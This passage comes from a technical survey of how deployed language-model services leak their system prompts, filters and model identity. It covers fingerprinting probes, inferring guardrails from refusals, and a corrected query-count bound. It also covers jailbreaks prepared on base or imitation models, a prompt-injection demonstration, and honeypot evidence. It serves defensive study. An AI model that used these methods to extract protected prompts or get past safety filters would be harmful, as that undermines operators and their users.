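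The team ran the output filter and the full combination three times each, for 15,000 attacks in total, and recorded no leaks. However, the filter blocks replies that contain text from the system prompt, and the scoring counts a leak only if it finds such text, so the filter removes almost exactly the replies that would count as leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring miss paraphrases and encoded text, and Sahu and colleagues found that models often disclose protected content in an altered form. The experiment is good evidence that a simple program can stop exact copies of a password, but it barely tests whether the meaning of the instructions stays hidden. An output filter also gives attackers a new signal, since a blocked reply suggests that the model was about to say something protected.

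The last row complicates the paper's conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. With all the other defences in place but no output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst score was 0.10, below the score for revealing even one secret. The defences that broke were each used alone. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

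With default safety settings and no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 also disclosed all three secrets, both within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score. Each model acted as its own attacker, so Claude's slower result may partly reflect a weaker attack.

Another approach is to look for extraction attempts spread over several messages. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that does this without seeing the system prompt or the replies. Against two adaptive attacks, it kept exact leaks at or below 1% and partial leaks between 1% and 9%.

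### Identifying and imitating safety filters

Safety filters can be inferred too. Yang, Wu and colleagues used refusals alone to tell whether a service used any of four well-known open-source filters, and they were right in every test. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained imitations of the hidden filters in ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85. They used the services' full replies and scores rather than refusals alone, and their copies were still more permissive than the originals.

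Refusals are enough to infer a filter, even though it often returns only "allowed" or "blocked". A single verdict at most divides the possible filters into those that would block the request and those that would let it through, whereas a written reply can contain many clues at once. But an outsider can choose the requests and combine the verdicts to narrow down the possible filters.

The most useful requests for identifying a filter are harmless ones that it blocks by mistake and other filters allow. Suppose a bank's chatbot uses filter A, B or C. Only A blocks "How do I kill a standing order?", and only B blocks "Can I get a loan to shoot a film?" If the chatbot answers both questions, it uses C. A longer list of questions could distinguish many more filters. Repeating a question matters less here than when comparing written replies, because a filter usually returns the same result for the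 same text.

As with identifying models, this works only if the right answer is on the outsider's list. A bank that wrote its own rules could be mistaken for a user of C. A refusal can also come from the model after the filter has allowed the request, so the outsider has to ask questions that models normally answer.

### Should operators treat system prompts as public?

Zheng and colleagues argue that current technology can't keep system prompts secret, and xAI already publishes Grok's. On this view, an operator should write the prompt expecting customers to read it.

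Operators have reasons to disagree. Developing a good prompt takes work, and a competitor who obtains it can copy the application. A prompt may also contain private data, or defence rules that an attacker can use to learn what the model will refuse. OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of security risks, includes system prompt leakage in its top ten risks for language model applications. When Yang, Zeng and colleagues reported their findings to the six platforms, Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The other four acknowledged the problem without rating it.

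Keeping a prompt secret is hardest to justify as a way to protect passwords and private data, even though their exposure does the most harm. An operator can keep a key in a separate program that the model calls when needed, as Deep and colleagues recommend, so the model has no key to reveal. Secrecy makes more sense as protection against copying. Even an imperfect defence helps, because a competitor who gets only a rough paraphrase of a 4,000-token prompt has to work out the rest. But Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested seven existing defences and found that the ones that protected prompts best also made the applications less useful.

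Defence rules are a harder case. Hiding them may slow an attacker down, but an operator can't rely on that when 89% of applications leak and refusals reveal the forbidden topics. A sensible compromise is to ask the model not to recite its prompt and put nothing in the prompt that would do serious harm if leaked. The bank loses little if customers learn that its chatbot won't discuss investments. If it wants to keep the fee waiver secret, it should leave the rule out of the prompt and let a separate program decide who gets the waiver.

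## How much does each reply leak?

A reply that shows only whether the service refused can leak at most one bit of information. A written reply can leak more, and attacks seem to need far fewer attempts when the service also shows the model's reasoning or the probabilities behind its words. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) proposes a formula that uses the leak per query to calculate the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. The paper's measurements are more useful than its formula, which overestimates this number for small secrets and could lead an operator who relied on it to set query limits too high.

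### Entropy and mutual information

A bit is the amount of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Entropy extends this to outcomes that aren't equally likely. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Here log₂(x) is the number of times 1 has to double to reach x, so log₂(8) is 3.

Suppose the bank's chatbot refuses a question about shares half the time. The entropy of whether it refuses next time is then 1 bit. If it refuses nine times in ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because an outsider can usually guess the outcome. If it always refuses, the entropy is zero. Because there are only two outcomes, the entropy depends only on the probability of a refusal, p, and is called the binary entropy, h(p).

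Entropy measures how unpredictable a reply is, not how much it reveals. A chatbot that refused on the toss of a coin would produce one bit of entropy per reply and reveal nothing about its instructions. The leak is the mutual information between the reply Z and the hidden fact T:

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

The first term is the outsider's uncertainty about T beforehand, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the reply. Say the bank's system prompt is equally likely to contain or not contain a ban on discussing investments. The outsider starts with one bit of uncertainty, and the leak depends on how much the ban changes the chatbot's behaviour:

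| Refusals with the ban | Refusals without it | Leak per query |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 56% | 44% | 0.01 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The total leak from several replies can be less than the sum of their individual leaks. Two replies from the second row leak 0.74 bits together instead of 1.06, because the second reply partly repeats information from the first.

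A request for a poem is a poor probe because most of the entropy in the reply comes from chance and little from the model's identity.

### Identifying one of 42 models

Pasquini and colleagues tested LLMmap on 42 models. If all 42 are equally likely, identifying one with certainty takes log₂(42), or about 5.4 bits. Someone who accepts a few mistakes needs slightly less. Fano's inequality, which Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s, gives the least information that M equally likely possibilities require if the final guess is wrong with probability ε:

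information needed ≥ log₂(M) − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

The two subtracted terms are the uncertainty that may remain. Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain them in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. The first, h(ε), is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The second is the uncertainty about which of the other M − 1 possibilities is true when the guess is wrong, which happens a fraction ε of the time.

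For 42 models and 95% accuracy, this comes to 5.39 − 0.29 − 0.27, or about 4.8 bits. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit, so the outsider needs at least five replies, even if every one is perfectly informative. Five still aren't enough, because they have only 32 possible outcomes and so can identify at most 32 of the 42 models, or 76%. Six would be enough. Fano's inequality can rule out an attack that is too short, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack of the minimum length will work.

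Attackers can identify a model faster from written replies. LLMmap reached about 90% accuracy with three replies. That accuracy requires at least 4.4 bits of information, or almost 1.5 bits per reply.

Fano's inequality also applies when an outsider chooses each question after reading the earlier replies. Scarlett and Cevher show that the total leakage still can't exceed the sum of what each reply leaks. Adapting helps because the outsider can pick more revealing questions.

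### The proposed minimum

Kaneko and Baldwin wanted a general rule for how fast any attack could succeed. They let T stand for whatever the attacker is after, such as a hidden prompt or whether a jailbreak works, and Z for everything the service shows in reply. If the attacker accepts a failure rate of ε, their claimed minimum is

number of queries ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

In the theorem, I is the leak from the most revealing query the attacker could send. At a failure rate of 1%, log₂(1/ε) is 6.6, so an attacker would need at least 664 queries if the leak were 0.01 bits per query. Doubling the leak would halve that minimum.

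They also argue that an attacker can match this minimum with the sequential probability ratio test, a method from the statistician Abraham Wald. It works like this in the bank example, using the third row of the table:

1. The outsider asks about investments and notes whether the chatbot refuses.
2. Each refusal counts as a small amount of evidence for the ban, and each answer as the same amount against it.
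3. The outsider keeps a running total and stops once it is large enough in either direction. For an error rate of 1%, that means when refusals lead answers by 20, or the reverse.

An attacker who happens to get clear evidence early can stop early, which saves queries compared with fixing the number in advance.

### Why the minimum is wrong

The formula overestimates the number of replies needed in the simplest case. If the chatbot always refuses a question under the ban and never refuses it without the ban, I is 1 bit and one reply is enough. The formula gives 6.6 replies, or 6.6 bits of information about a secret that contains only one bit.

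The error is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality requires the replies to supply at least the initial uncertainty minus whatever uncertainty may remain. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly state that the remaining uncertainty about a yes-or-no secret is below log₂(1/ε), but this doesn't support their conclusion that the replies must supply at least log₂(1/ε). It only shows that the replies must supply more than 1 − log₂(1/ε), which is negative at a 1% error rate and so rules out nothing.

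For a yes-or-no secret with even odds, the bound that Fano's inequality does support is

number of queries ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I

At a 1% error rate, 1 − h(ε) is 0.92. If each reply is perfectly informative, the bound is below one query, as it should be. If each reply leaks 0.01 bits, the bound is 92 queries, compared with 664 under the published formula.

The true requirement in the bank example lies between the two. The sequential test takes about 165 replies on average to reach a 1% error rate. Even an outsider who fixes the number of replies in advance and goes with the majority needs fewer than 400, which is still below the supposed minimum.

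The paper's test appears to match its minimum because of a second mistake. The paper equates I with the average of two divergences, which measure how different the replies look with and without the hidden fact. A bound in Scarlett and Cevher implies that I is at most half that average. In the bank example, I is a quarter of the average, or 0.01 bits instead of 0.04. With the correct value, the test needs about a quarter of the queries that the formula gives as the minimum. The formula still correctly shows here that the number of queries rises as the leak shrinks and grows only slowly as the attacker demands more certainty.

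For large secrets the formula errs in the other direction. It contains no term for the size of the secret, so it asks for the same amount of information whatever the attacker wants to learn:

| Secret (1% error rate) | Bits needed by Fano's inequality | Bits in the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a ban exists | 0.92 | 6.6 |
| Which of 42 models | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| A random ten-digit code | 33 | 6.6 |

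Dividing by the leak per query gives the minimum number of queries. For the ten-digit code, this minimum is valid but far too low to be useful. Kaneko and Baldwin derive a better bound for such cases, which does depend on the number of possibilities, and then simplify it to this formula.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments covered three kinds of attack: extracting system prompts, jailbreaking, and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. The seven models were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were tested only with jailbreaks. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the reply as harmful, and a text counted as recovered if its overlap with the original scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

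Kaneko and Baldwin varied what the attacker could see. Besides the answer, a service may return token probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each word or part of a word. Some services also show the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The paper gives these round figures for the queries needed:

| What the attacker sees | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Answers only | about 1,000 |
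| Answers and token probabilities | about 100 |
| Answers and reasoning | a few dozen |

The paper's results section reports that showing both extras cuts the number of queries about tenfold, but its conclusion reports a ten- to hundredfold cut. Because of the cap, no attack could be recorded as needing more than 2,000 queries, however hard the goal. Showing both extras clearly reduces the number of queries, but the figures are best treated as orders of magnitude.

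The main result is that doubling the leak roughly halved the number of queries adaptive attacks needed. On a graph of queries against leak with logarithmic scales, exact halving gives a slope of −1, and the slopes for the seven models ranged from −1.03 to −0.97. For fixed attacks, which only paraphrased the original request, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, so a larger leak helped little if at all. Part of this difference follows from the design, since the fixed attacks didn't use token probabilities and so couldn't get faster when the service returned them.

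The slopes support an inverse relation for the attacks Kaneko and Baldwin tried. Kaneko and Baldwin present this as confirmation of their theorem, but the correct bound has the same inverse relation, so the slopes aren't evidence for one formula over the other. They also note that no adaptive attack beat the claimed minimum, but this doesn't prove that a better attack couldn't use fewer queries.

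Another problem with applying the theorem to jailbreaks is that it concerns an attacker who wants to work out a fixed hidden fact, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak wants a request that works. An attacker could know for certain that a request will fail and still have no successful attack. In the experiments, T was a success label calculated from the reply itself, so for jailbreaks a reply nearly determines T, and the measured leak may largely reflect how often attempts succeed.

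That alone could produce something like the inverse relation. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the success label has an entropy of 0.011 bits and an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average. If one in 30 succeeds, the entropy is 0.21 bits and the average is 30 attempts. The leak goes up and the number of queries goes down, even if the attacker learns nothing from the replies. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same effect should have appeared in the fixed attacks, but the experiments don't separate it from the benefit of learning.

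### How reliable are the leak estimates?

Nobody can measure a chat service's leak directly, so Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it by training a neural network to tell real pairs of replies and success labels from mismatched ones. The estimate is meant to fall at or below the true leak. They used three methods and kept the highest result. They call this conservative, but the highest of three noisy estimates may be the highest because noise pushed it up.

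If the estimates are too low, an operator who relies on them could allow attackers too many queries. A service that is estimated to leak 0.01 bits per query but actually leaks 0.05 needs a query limit five times as strict.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a modest number of samples unless it makes assumptions about the data. With 1,000 samples, the guaranteed figure can't reliably exceed about 27 bits. The paper also identifies an error in the published accuracy guarantee for MINE, one of the three methods that Kaneko and Baldwin used. The 27-bit limit doesn't matter for a success label, which contains at most one bit, but it would matter for measuring how much replies reveal about the text of a system prompt, which can easily contain hundreds of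 bits.

### Setting a rate limit

*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, MBZUAI, suggests treating the leak as a budget. If each reply leaks I bits and the service allows N queries an hour, an attacker can learn at most N × I bits an hour. An operator who wants to show token probabilities could therefore compensate by allowing fewer queries.

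The idea is sound, but the published formula can make a limit look safer than it is. Suppose each reply leaks 0.01 bits about the ban on discussing investments and the bank allows 500 messages per account. According to the formula, an outsider needs at least 664 messages to be 99% sure about the ban, so a limit of 500 should keep it hidden. But the sequential test would usually finish after about 165 messages. Only a limit below 92 would guarantee that an outsider couldn't reach 99% accuracy, and a customer with a complicated mortgage question might well send several dozen messages.

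The operator also has to base any estimate of the leak on the most revealing question, because a sensible attacker will look for it. If one harmless question draws a refusal only when the ban exists, the attacker needs a single message, and no practical limit on messages will help. Attackers can also pool replies from several accounts, and what they learn stays useful until the operator changes the service.

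Rate limits therefore do little to protect small secrets such as the name of the model or the topic of a ban. They are more useful for a long random code, provided that no single reply reveals all of it. They can also slow jailbreaks that take hundreds of attempts. Kaneko and Baldwin describe a sharp jump in risk once a service leaks anything at all, with the number of queries an attack needs falling from about 1/ε to log(1/ε), but their theorems don't derive the first figure. The corrected bound has no such threshold, because halving the leak always doubles the minimum number of queries.

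### Hiding reasoning and token probabilities

The experiments give operators a good reason to hide token probabilities and reasoning from people they don't trust. The bank's customers have no use for token probabilities, so the bank loses nothing by hiding them. The choice is harder for a company that sells access to developers, who use the probabilities to diagnose problems. Reasoning can help users check an answer, and MBZUAI doesn't recommend hiding it in every case.

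Hiding the reasoning display may not be enough, because a user can still ask a model to think step by step in an ordinary chat. The "reasoning" studied for GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models was text they wrote in response to that kind of instruction. All the models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and the paper doesn't test whether newer ones reveal as much in their reasoning.

Another option is to make replies less random. When Kaneko and Baldwin lowered the randomness settings, the measured leak fell and attacks took more queries. But less random text is duller and more repetitive. Lowering randomness may also make a service's software and hardware easier to identify, as it did in tests by Wimbauer and colleagues.

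All these experiments left the full text of each answer visible, including any refusal, so they can't show how much an operator would gain by replacing refusals with a fixed message.

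## Does knowing the target make attacks succeed more often?

Knowing which model a service uses probably helps an attacker, at least if the attacker can download that model or a close relative. It is less clear how much an attacker gains from reading each refusal, because most experiments don't separate that from the benefit of trying again. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared attackers who fingerprint a service before attacking it with attackers who don't.

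### Why the model's identity should matter

Knowing the target mainly helps an attacker practise. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker who has identified an open model can download a copy and use it to prepare an attack without contacting the real service. The attacker can also use the weights to calculate which changes to a message would push the model towards a particular reply, which is more efficient than guessing. If the model is closed, the attacker can practise through the vendor's interface. Someone who learned that the bank's chatbot runs on GPT-4o could buy access to GPT-4o from OpenAI and contact the bank only with the finished attack.

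This avoids the bank's message limits and gives the bank little to notice. With a closed model, though, the vendor can see the practice attempts and may close the account.

Some weaknesses also affect only one version of a model, just as many security holes in Fyodor's day affected only one version of an operating system. Pasquini and colleagues mention "glitch tokens", odd fragments of text that a particular model handles badly.

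A practice copy lacks the bank's system prompt and filters, so an attack that works on the copy may never reach the bank's model. An attacker would also want to know about the filters.

### The two-stage demonstration

Pasquini and colleagues tried the full sequence once, in a simulation on their own computers. The target was HuggingChat, an open-source chat program that can search the web, running Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with a randomly chosen system prompt. Playing an attacker who didn't know the model, they sent LLMmap's eight probes through the ordinary chat window, and the tool ranked the right model first.

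They then used a local copy of Phi-3-mini to prepare a prompt injection, which they put in a simulated web page. When a search brought up that page, the chatbot's reply promoted an invented cryptocurrency. The attacker had contacted the application only for the eight probes and the attack itself.

The demonstration shows that fingerprinting and a tailored prompt injection can work together. But a single success isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and the demonstration didn't include an attack without fingerprinting for comparison. An off-the-shelf prompt injection might have worked just as well on Phi-3-mini. Pasquini and colleagues refer readers to an earlier paper on the injection method for a comparison of tailored and untailored injections.

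### Attacks prepared on the base model

Many companies finetune an open model, training it further on their own data, and keep the result private. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing the original "base" model helps someone attack the private version. Their study is the closest thing to a controlled test of how knowing a model's identity affects attacks.

The team took eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and finetuned each separately for five tasks, such as coding and school mathematics, producing 40 targets. They prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests. Except in a few comparisons that gave the attacker full access to the target, the attacker sent nothing to the target beforehand and saw none of its replies. Any advantage from knowing the base model therefore can't have come from reading refusals.

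Three versions of the same basic attack differ in what the attacker had to practise on. These are averages over the eight base models:

| What the attacker practised on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The finetuned target itself | 50% |
| Its base model | 22% |
| A mix of models, chosen without knowing the base | 13% |

Knowing the base model helped against six of the eight models. Against DeepSeek's model, the tailored and untailored attacks did about equally well. Against the smaller Llama 2 model, the untailored attack succeeded 40% of the time and the tailored one 24%, possibly because the mix happened to include a close relative of Llama 2.

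The choice of method mattered more than knowing the base model. Among the attacks prepared on the base model, average success ranged from 6.5% to 76%, and Tan and colleagues designed the best one themselves. An older method that needs no practice model averaged 17%, not far below the 22% in the table. The 76% shows what a skilled attacker can do with the base model, but it is weak evidence of how much knowing the base model helps, because nobody put the same effort into an untailored attack.

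Tan and colleagues also found that jailbreaks prepared on a target's own base model worked significantly better than those prepared on an unrelated one. An attacker whose fingerprinting tool gave the wrong answer would be preparing jailbreaks on an unrelated model.

In these tests the attacker already knew the base model. A real attacker would have to identify it, and finetuning can make that harder. Of the five modified versions of Llama 3.1 that Pasquini and colleagues tested, the one finetuned on medical data had the fingerprint furthest from the original's. It named OpenAI as its developer and structured its refusals differently from the original. The most heavily finetuned models may therefore be the hardest to match to a base model.

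### When a similar model is close enough

An attacker may not need the exact model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) examines when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. The study used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests produced 10,329 attempts, and each model answered every attempt ten times. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

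To measure how similar two models are inside, the team gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded their activations. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts that the model represented most similarly. The two models' lists were then compared:

similarity = (pairs of prompts on both models' lists) / (pairs on either model's list)

Next they checked how well an attempt's average score on a practice model predicted whether it would succeed on a target. They measured this for all 380 practice-target pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Prediction was generally better for more similar models. No highly similar pair predicted poorly, though some dissimilar pairs also predicted well. The link between similarity and prediction was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

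This measure shows whether an attacker can learn, by practising on one model, which attempts are worth sending to another, but not how much the attacker's success rate would rise. Knowing which attempts to send is still valuable to someone who has a long list of possible attacks and can only risk sending a few messages to the bank.

Similar models might share weaknesses for some other reason, such as similar safety training, so Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly. In each of three pairs of models, they trained one to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In the pair that changed most, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it imitated.

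The imitator's training data included no refusals from the original. An attacker could therefore gain some of the benefit of a practice copy without triggering a refusal or learning the model's name. But collecting 52,000 answers from the bank's chatbot would be slow and conspicuous. If the model is available elsewhere, identifying it is much easier, since LLMmap needs only eight answers.

An attack's success on a new model depends on more than that model's similarity to the one it was made for. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 attack strings for a small Llama 3.2 model and another 10,000 for a small Qwen 2.5 model. The strings made for Llama, which had the stronger safety training, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings worked on Llama. Similarity can't explain this difference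 because it is the same in both directions. With only two models, the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the common-sense view that a weakly defended target is easy to attack whether or not the attacker knows what it is.

Ball and colleagues also looked for predictors of success in a model's activations, using a direction much like Xu and Sheng's refusal vectors. A string was more likely to work on a new request if it pushed the activations further away from refusal, and if the request had triggered refusal less strongly to begin with. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered little. Measuring activations requires the model's weights, which gives attackers another reason to find out whether a service runs on an open model.

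### How much do refusals help?

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, argue that ordinary refusals help attackers by showing them which attempts failed. Their defence, ProAct, replaces refusals with fake successes. To support the argument, they tested PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites its request after each failure, against an input filter. They reported the share of 100 samples that had succeeded after each attempt. For comparison, the last column below gives calculated results for an attacker who learns nothing and has an independent 12% chance of success on each attempt.

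| Attempt | Succeeded so far | With no learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 23% |
| 3 | 36% | 32% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 47% |

The final 100% may simply reflect which attacks Zhao and colleagues included. They label the figures as results for "successful" PAIR attacks. If they included only attacks that eventually worked, the last figure had to be 100%.

Other results in the same paper make that more likely. Across six models and four sets of harmful requests, PAIR never succeeded more than 90% of the time, even without a filter. On 3,817 requests to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, PAIR's success rate was 2.2% without the paper's input filter and 0.9% with it. Alternatively, the team may have counted an attempt as successful once it got past the filter, whether or not the model then gave a harmful answer. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that five attempts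 are enough to defeat a filter.

The timing of the successes is more informative. Twelve attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 44 on the fourth, which suggests that later attempts were more likely to work. If every attempt had been equally likely to work, the first would have produced the most successes, even in a sample of only successful attacks.

The experiment doesn't show that the refusals caused the improvement, because it had no comparison group of attackers who couldn't see the replies. PAIR might have improved just by not repeating requests it had already tried, which it could have done without any feedback. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of a refusal's wording from the effect of being refused. If attackers benefit only from knowing that they were refused, rewriting the bank's stock message won't help.

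*AutoAdv* (2025) leaves the same question open. Its attacks succeeded 35% of the time with a single message and 86% of the time in conversations of up to five messages. Five independent tries, each with a 35% chance, would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so extra tries alone could explain the increase. They probably don't explain all of it, because some requests are harder than others and repeating a hard one helps less.

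A fairer test gives every attack the same number of tries. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this and found that the way an attack composed its messages explained most of the differences in success, while revising failed messages brought moderate gains. Some of the attacks also used earlier replies to compose new messages, so feedback could help more than the gain from revision shows. Kaneko and Baldwin's comparison of adaptive and fixed attacks also suggests that feedback helps.

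Reading refusals therefore probably helps attackers, but there is no reliable estimate of how much. A better experiment would give two groups of attackers the same model, requests and number of attempts, but show only one group the refusals. The other group would write each new attempt without knowing how the last one went.

### Do real attackers identify the model first?

Some attackers fingerprint models, though apparently more often to find one they can use for free than to prepare a jailbreak. Most of the evidence comes from honeypots, decoy servers that security companies set up to record what intruders do.

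GreyNoise's *Threat actors actively targeting LLMs* describes a large search for model endpoints (the addresses at which software reaches a model) that began on 28 December 2025. In eleven days, two internet addresses opened 80,469 sessions and tried more than 73 endpoints, covering every major model family, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The messages were harmless, probably so that the senders could identify the models without setting off alarms. In nearly 18,000 of them, the senders directly asked which model was answering. Both addresses had previously been used to exploit known security holes, and GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was building a list of targets.

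The purpose of such a list is open to interpretation. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reported repeatedly seeing the same question in honeypot logs, and thought the senders were looking for unprotected models to use, not necessarily exploit. In IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), GreyNoise's Bob Rudis said models handle the question differently, so the answers can help tell them apart. He thought the resulting list would be valuable to brokers who sell access to other people's models.

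Few of these visitors needed a tool as sophisticated as LLMmap. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports that honeypots running from February to June 2026 received about 31,000 requests for the server's list of models, but only 446 for a model to identify itself. Servers of this kind often give the list to anyone, much as 1990s servers displayed their banners. Some visitors also tried to extract system prompts. Zenity Labs notes that security researchers use the same techniques, but other security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious.

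Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes the clearest case of attackers acting on a model's identity. Intruders who had got into decoy proxies, programs that pass requests on to several companies' models, asked which model was answering before deciding what to do next. According to Wiz, the answer lets an attacker choose between stealing the access keys, running up usage at the owner's expense and moving on. The intruders had also adapted their tools, though to the particular proxy software rather than to the model.

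None of these reports describes anyone using refusals to identify a model, or tailoring a jailbreak to a model they had identified. The absence of such cases is more telling because all three companies sell security products and have some interest in making the threat sound serious.

But honeypots could easily miss such an attack, because they attract people who scan the whole internet for unprotected servers. Someone targeting one bank would go straight to its chatbot, where there is no list of models to read and the first few probes would look like questions from a confused customer.

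## Does giving every refusal the same wording stop the leak?

Uniform refusals remove some clues, but they don't hide which model a service uses. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, a fixed refusal cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but using other probes brought it back to about its original level. Uniform wording is more useful for hiding whether the model or a filter declined a request, provided that a delay or an error code doesn't reveal which one did.

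### Disguising the replies

Pasquini and colleagues assumed an operator who knows which kinds of probe to expect. An attacker can get around a list of banned probes by rewording them, so the operator checks the model's replies instead. A program flags any reply that names the model or its maker, or that contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot provide". Such replies usually mean someone has asked for the model's name or for harmful help, the two most effective kinds of probe.

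The team tried two replacements for flagged replies:

- a fixed sentence, "I cannot answer that";
- a reply to the same message from another model, picked at random from the 42 in the study.

The fixed sentence and the replies from other models both reduced LLMmap's accuracy by more than 50%, and the replies from other models reduced it further. Accuracy started at 95%, so it ended below 48% whether "50%" means half of the original accuracy or 50 percentage points.

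The drop is surprisingly large, since only three of LLMmap's eight probes are of the two targeted kinds. The program may have flagged replies to other probes too, for example when a model mentioned its maker while describing its training. Another likely reason is that the classifier was trained on undisguised replies. An attacker who knew about the defence could retrain it on disguised ones, but Pasquini and colleagues don't report doing so.

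### Missing evidence and false evidence

A simplified example shows why another model's reply can hinder identification more than a fixed sentence can. Suppose the bank uses model A, and an outsider has narrowed the possibilities to A or B. If each genuine reply favours A by 3 to 1, the odds in favour of A after five of them are 3⁵, or 243 to 1.

If the next three replies are fixed refusals, the odds stay at 243 to 1, because the bank would send the same sentence whichever model it used. If model B writes those three replies, each reply divides the odds by 3, leaving them at 9 to 1. The outsider loses three useful replies in both cases, but B's replies also cancel the evidence from three genuine ones. In the LLMmap test, the replacement replies came from random models, so they would have pulled the classifier towards several wrong answers.

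False replies work better than a fixed sentence only if the outsider trusts them. Someone who knows that the bank swaps its refusals can ignore them and return to 243 to 1, because a reply from a randomly chosen model reveals no more about the real one than a fixed sentence does. A fixed sentence can also mislead a classifier that has never seen it, if it resembles one model's usual refusal.

Some developers may now be swapping replies for a different reason. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a setting that sends a refused request to another Claude model and returns that model's answer. The service then tries to keep the conversation on the second model for about an hour. An outsider who sends several probes in one conversation could get replies from two models without realising it. But either the developer lists the replacements or Anthropic recommends one for each type of refusal,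 so the swap follows a pattern that an attacker could learn, and the replies would still point to Claude.

### Asking different questions

An attacker can also avoid the disguised replies. Pasquini and colleagues replaced the name questions and harmful requests with probes from the other families, such as questions about training data. Accuracy returned to roughly what the original eight probes achieved on an undefended service.

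Ordinary requests are even harder to block. The 30 everyday tasks that gave LLMmap about 90% accuracy came from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions. An attacker can draw a new set and retrain the classifier on it, so the operator can't prepare a list of suspicious questions. The main drawback for the attacker is having to send up to 30 messages instead of eight, which matters mostly if the service watches for repeated probing.

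### Can a useful model hide its identity?

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting is probably unavoidable. Operating systems differ in identifying details that don't affect what they do, such as the order of certain markers in a packet, so their makers could standardize these details and lose nothing. But a language model's answers are the product, so changing them enough to hide the model may also make it less useful. To block all five families of probe, a service would have to stop discussing contested public questions and stop responding normally to garbled messages.

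The argument is persuasive but not a proof. Two answers can be equally useful and still differ in style, which is part of what the classifier detects. The bank could have a second model rewrite every answer in a house style, though Pasquini and colleagues didn't test this. Rewriting would add cost and delay, and an outsider might identify the second model instead.

Even if the conclusion is right, it applies only to the model's identity. Uniform refusals could still be useful if the bank also wants to hide its instructions and filters. Ordinary answers reveal less about those, since a rule against investment advice, for example, shows up mainly when someone asks for it.

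### Hiding who refused

Figures from *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) show how much uniform wording could hide. The study tested a service made up of an input filter called Jev, a model and an output filter. In one test set of 250 harmless requests, many of which look harmful, the service refused 27. Jev blocked 24 of these, and the model declined the other three.

If Jev and the model worded their refusals differently, an outsider could sort the 27 refusals into two groups. Uniform wording makes them all look the same, but someone who guessed "filter" every time would still be right 89% of the time. Different wording would therefore have leaked at most about 0.5 bits per refusal about which one refused. Uniform wording would hide more in a service where the filter and the model refused equally often.

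To get this benefit, the operator has to choose the sentence carefully. Li and colleagues compared the refusals of 16 models and found that some older models already have a nearly fixed one. Of the 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, 72% read "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama 3.1 usually wrote "I can't fulfill that request" in its 8-billion-parameter version and "I can't assist with that request" in its 70-billion-parameter version. If a bank let GPT-4o refuse in its own words, the refusals would be fairly uniform but would still point to GPT-4o.

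The sentence must also be the same for every part of the service. Amazon Bedrock asks operators to write one message for blocked prompts and another for blocked replies. In the example in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a chatbot that mustn't discuss heavy metal has these two:

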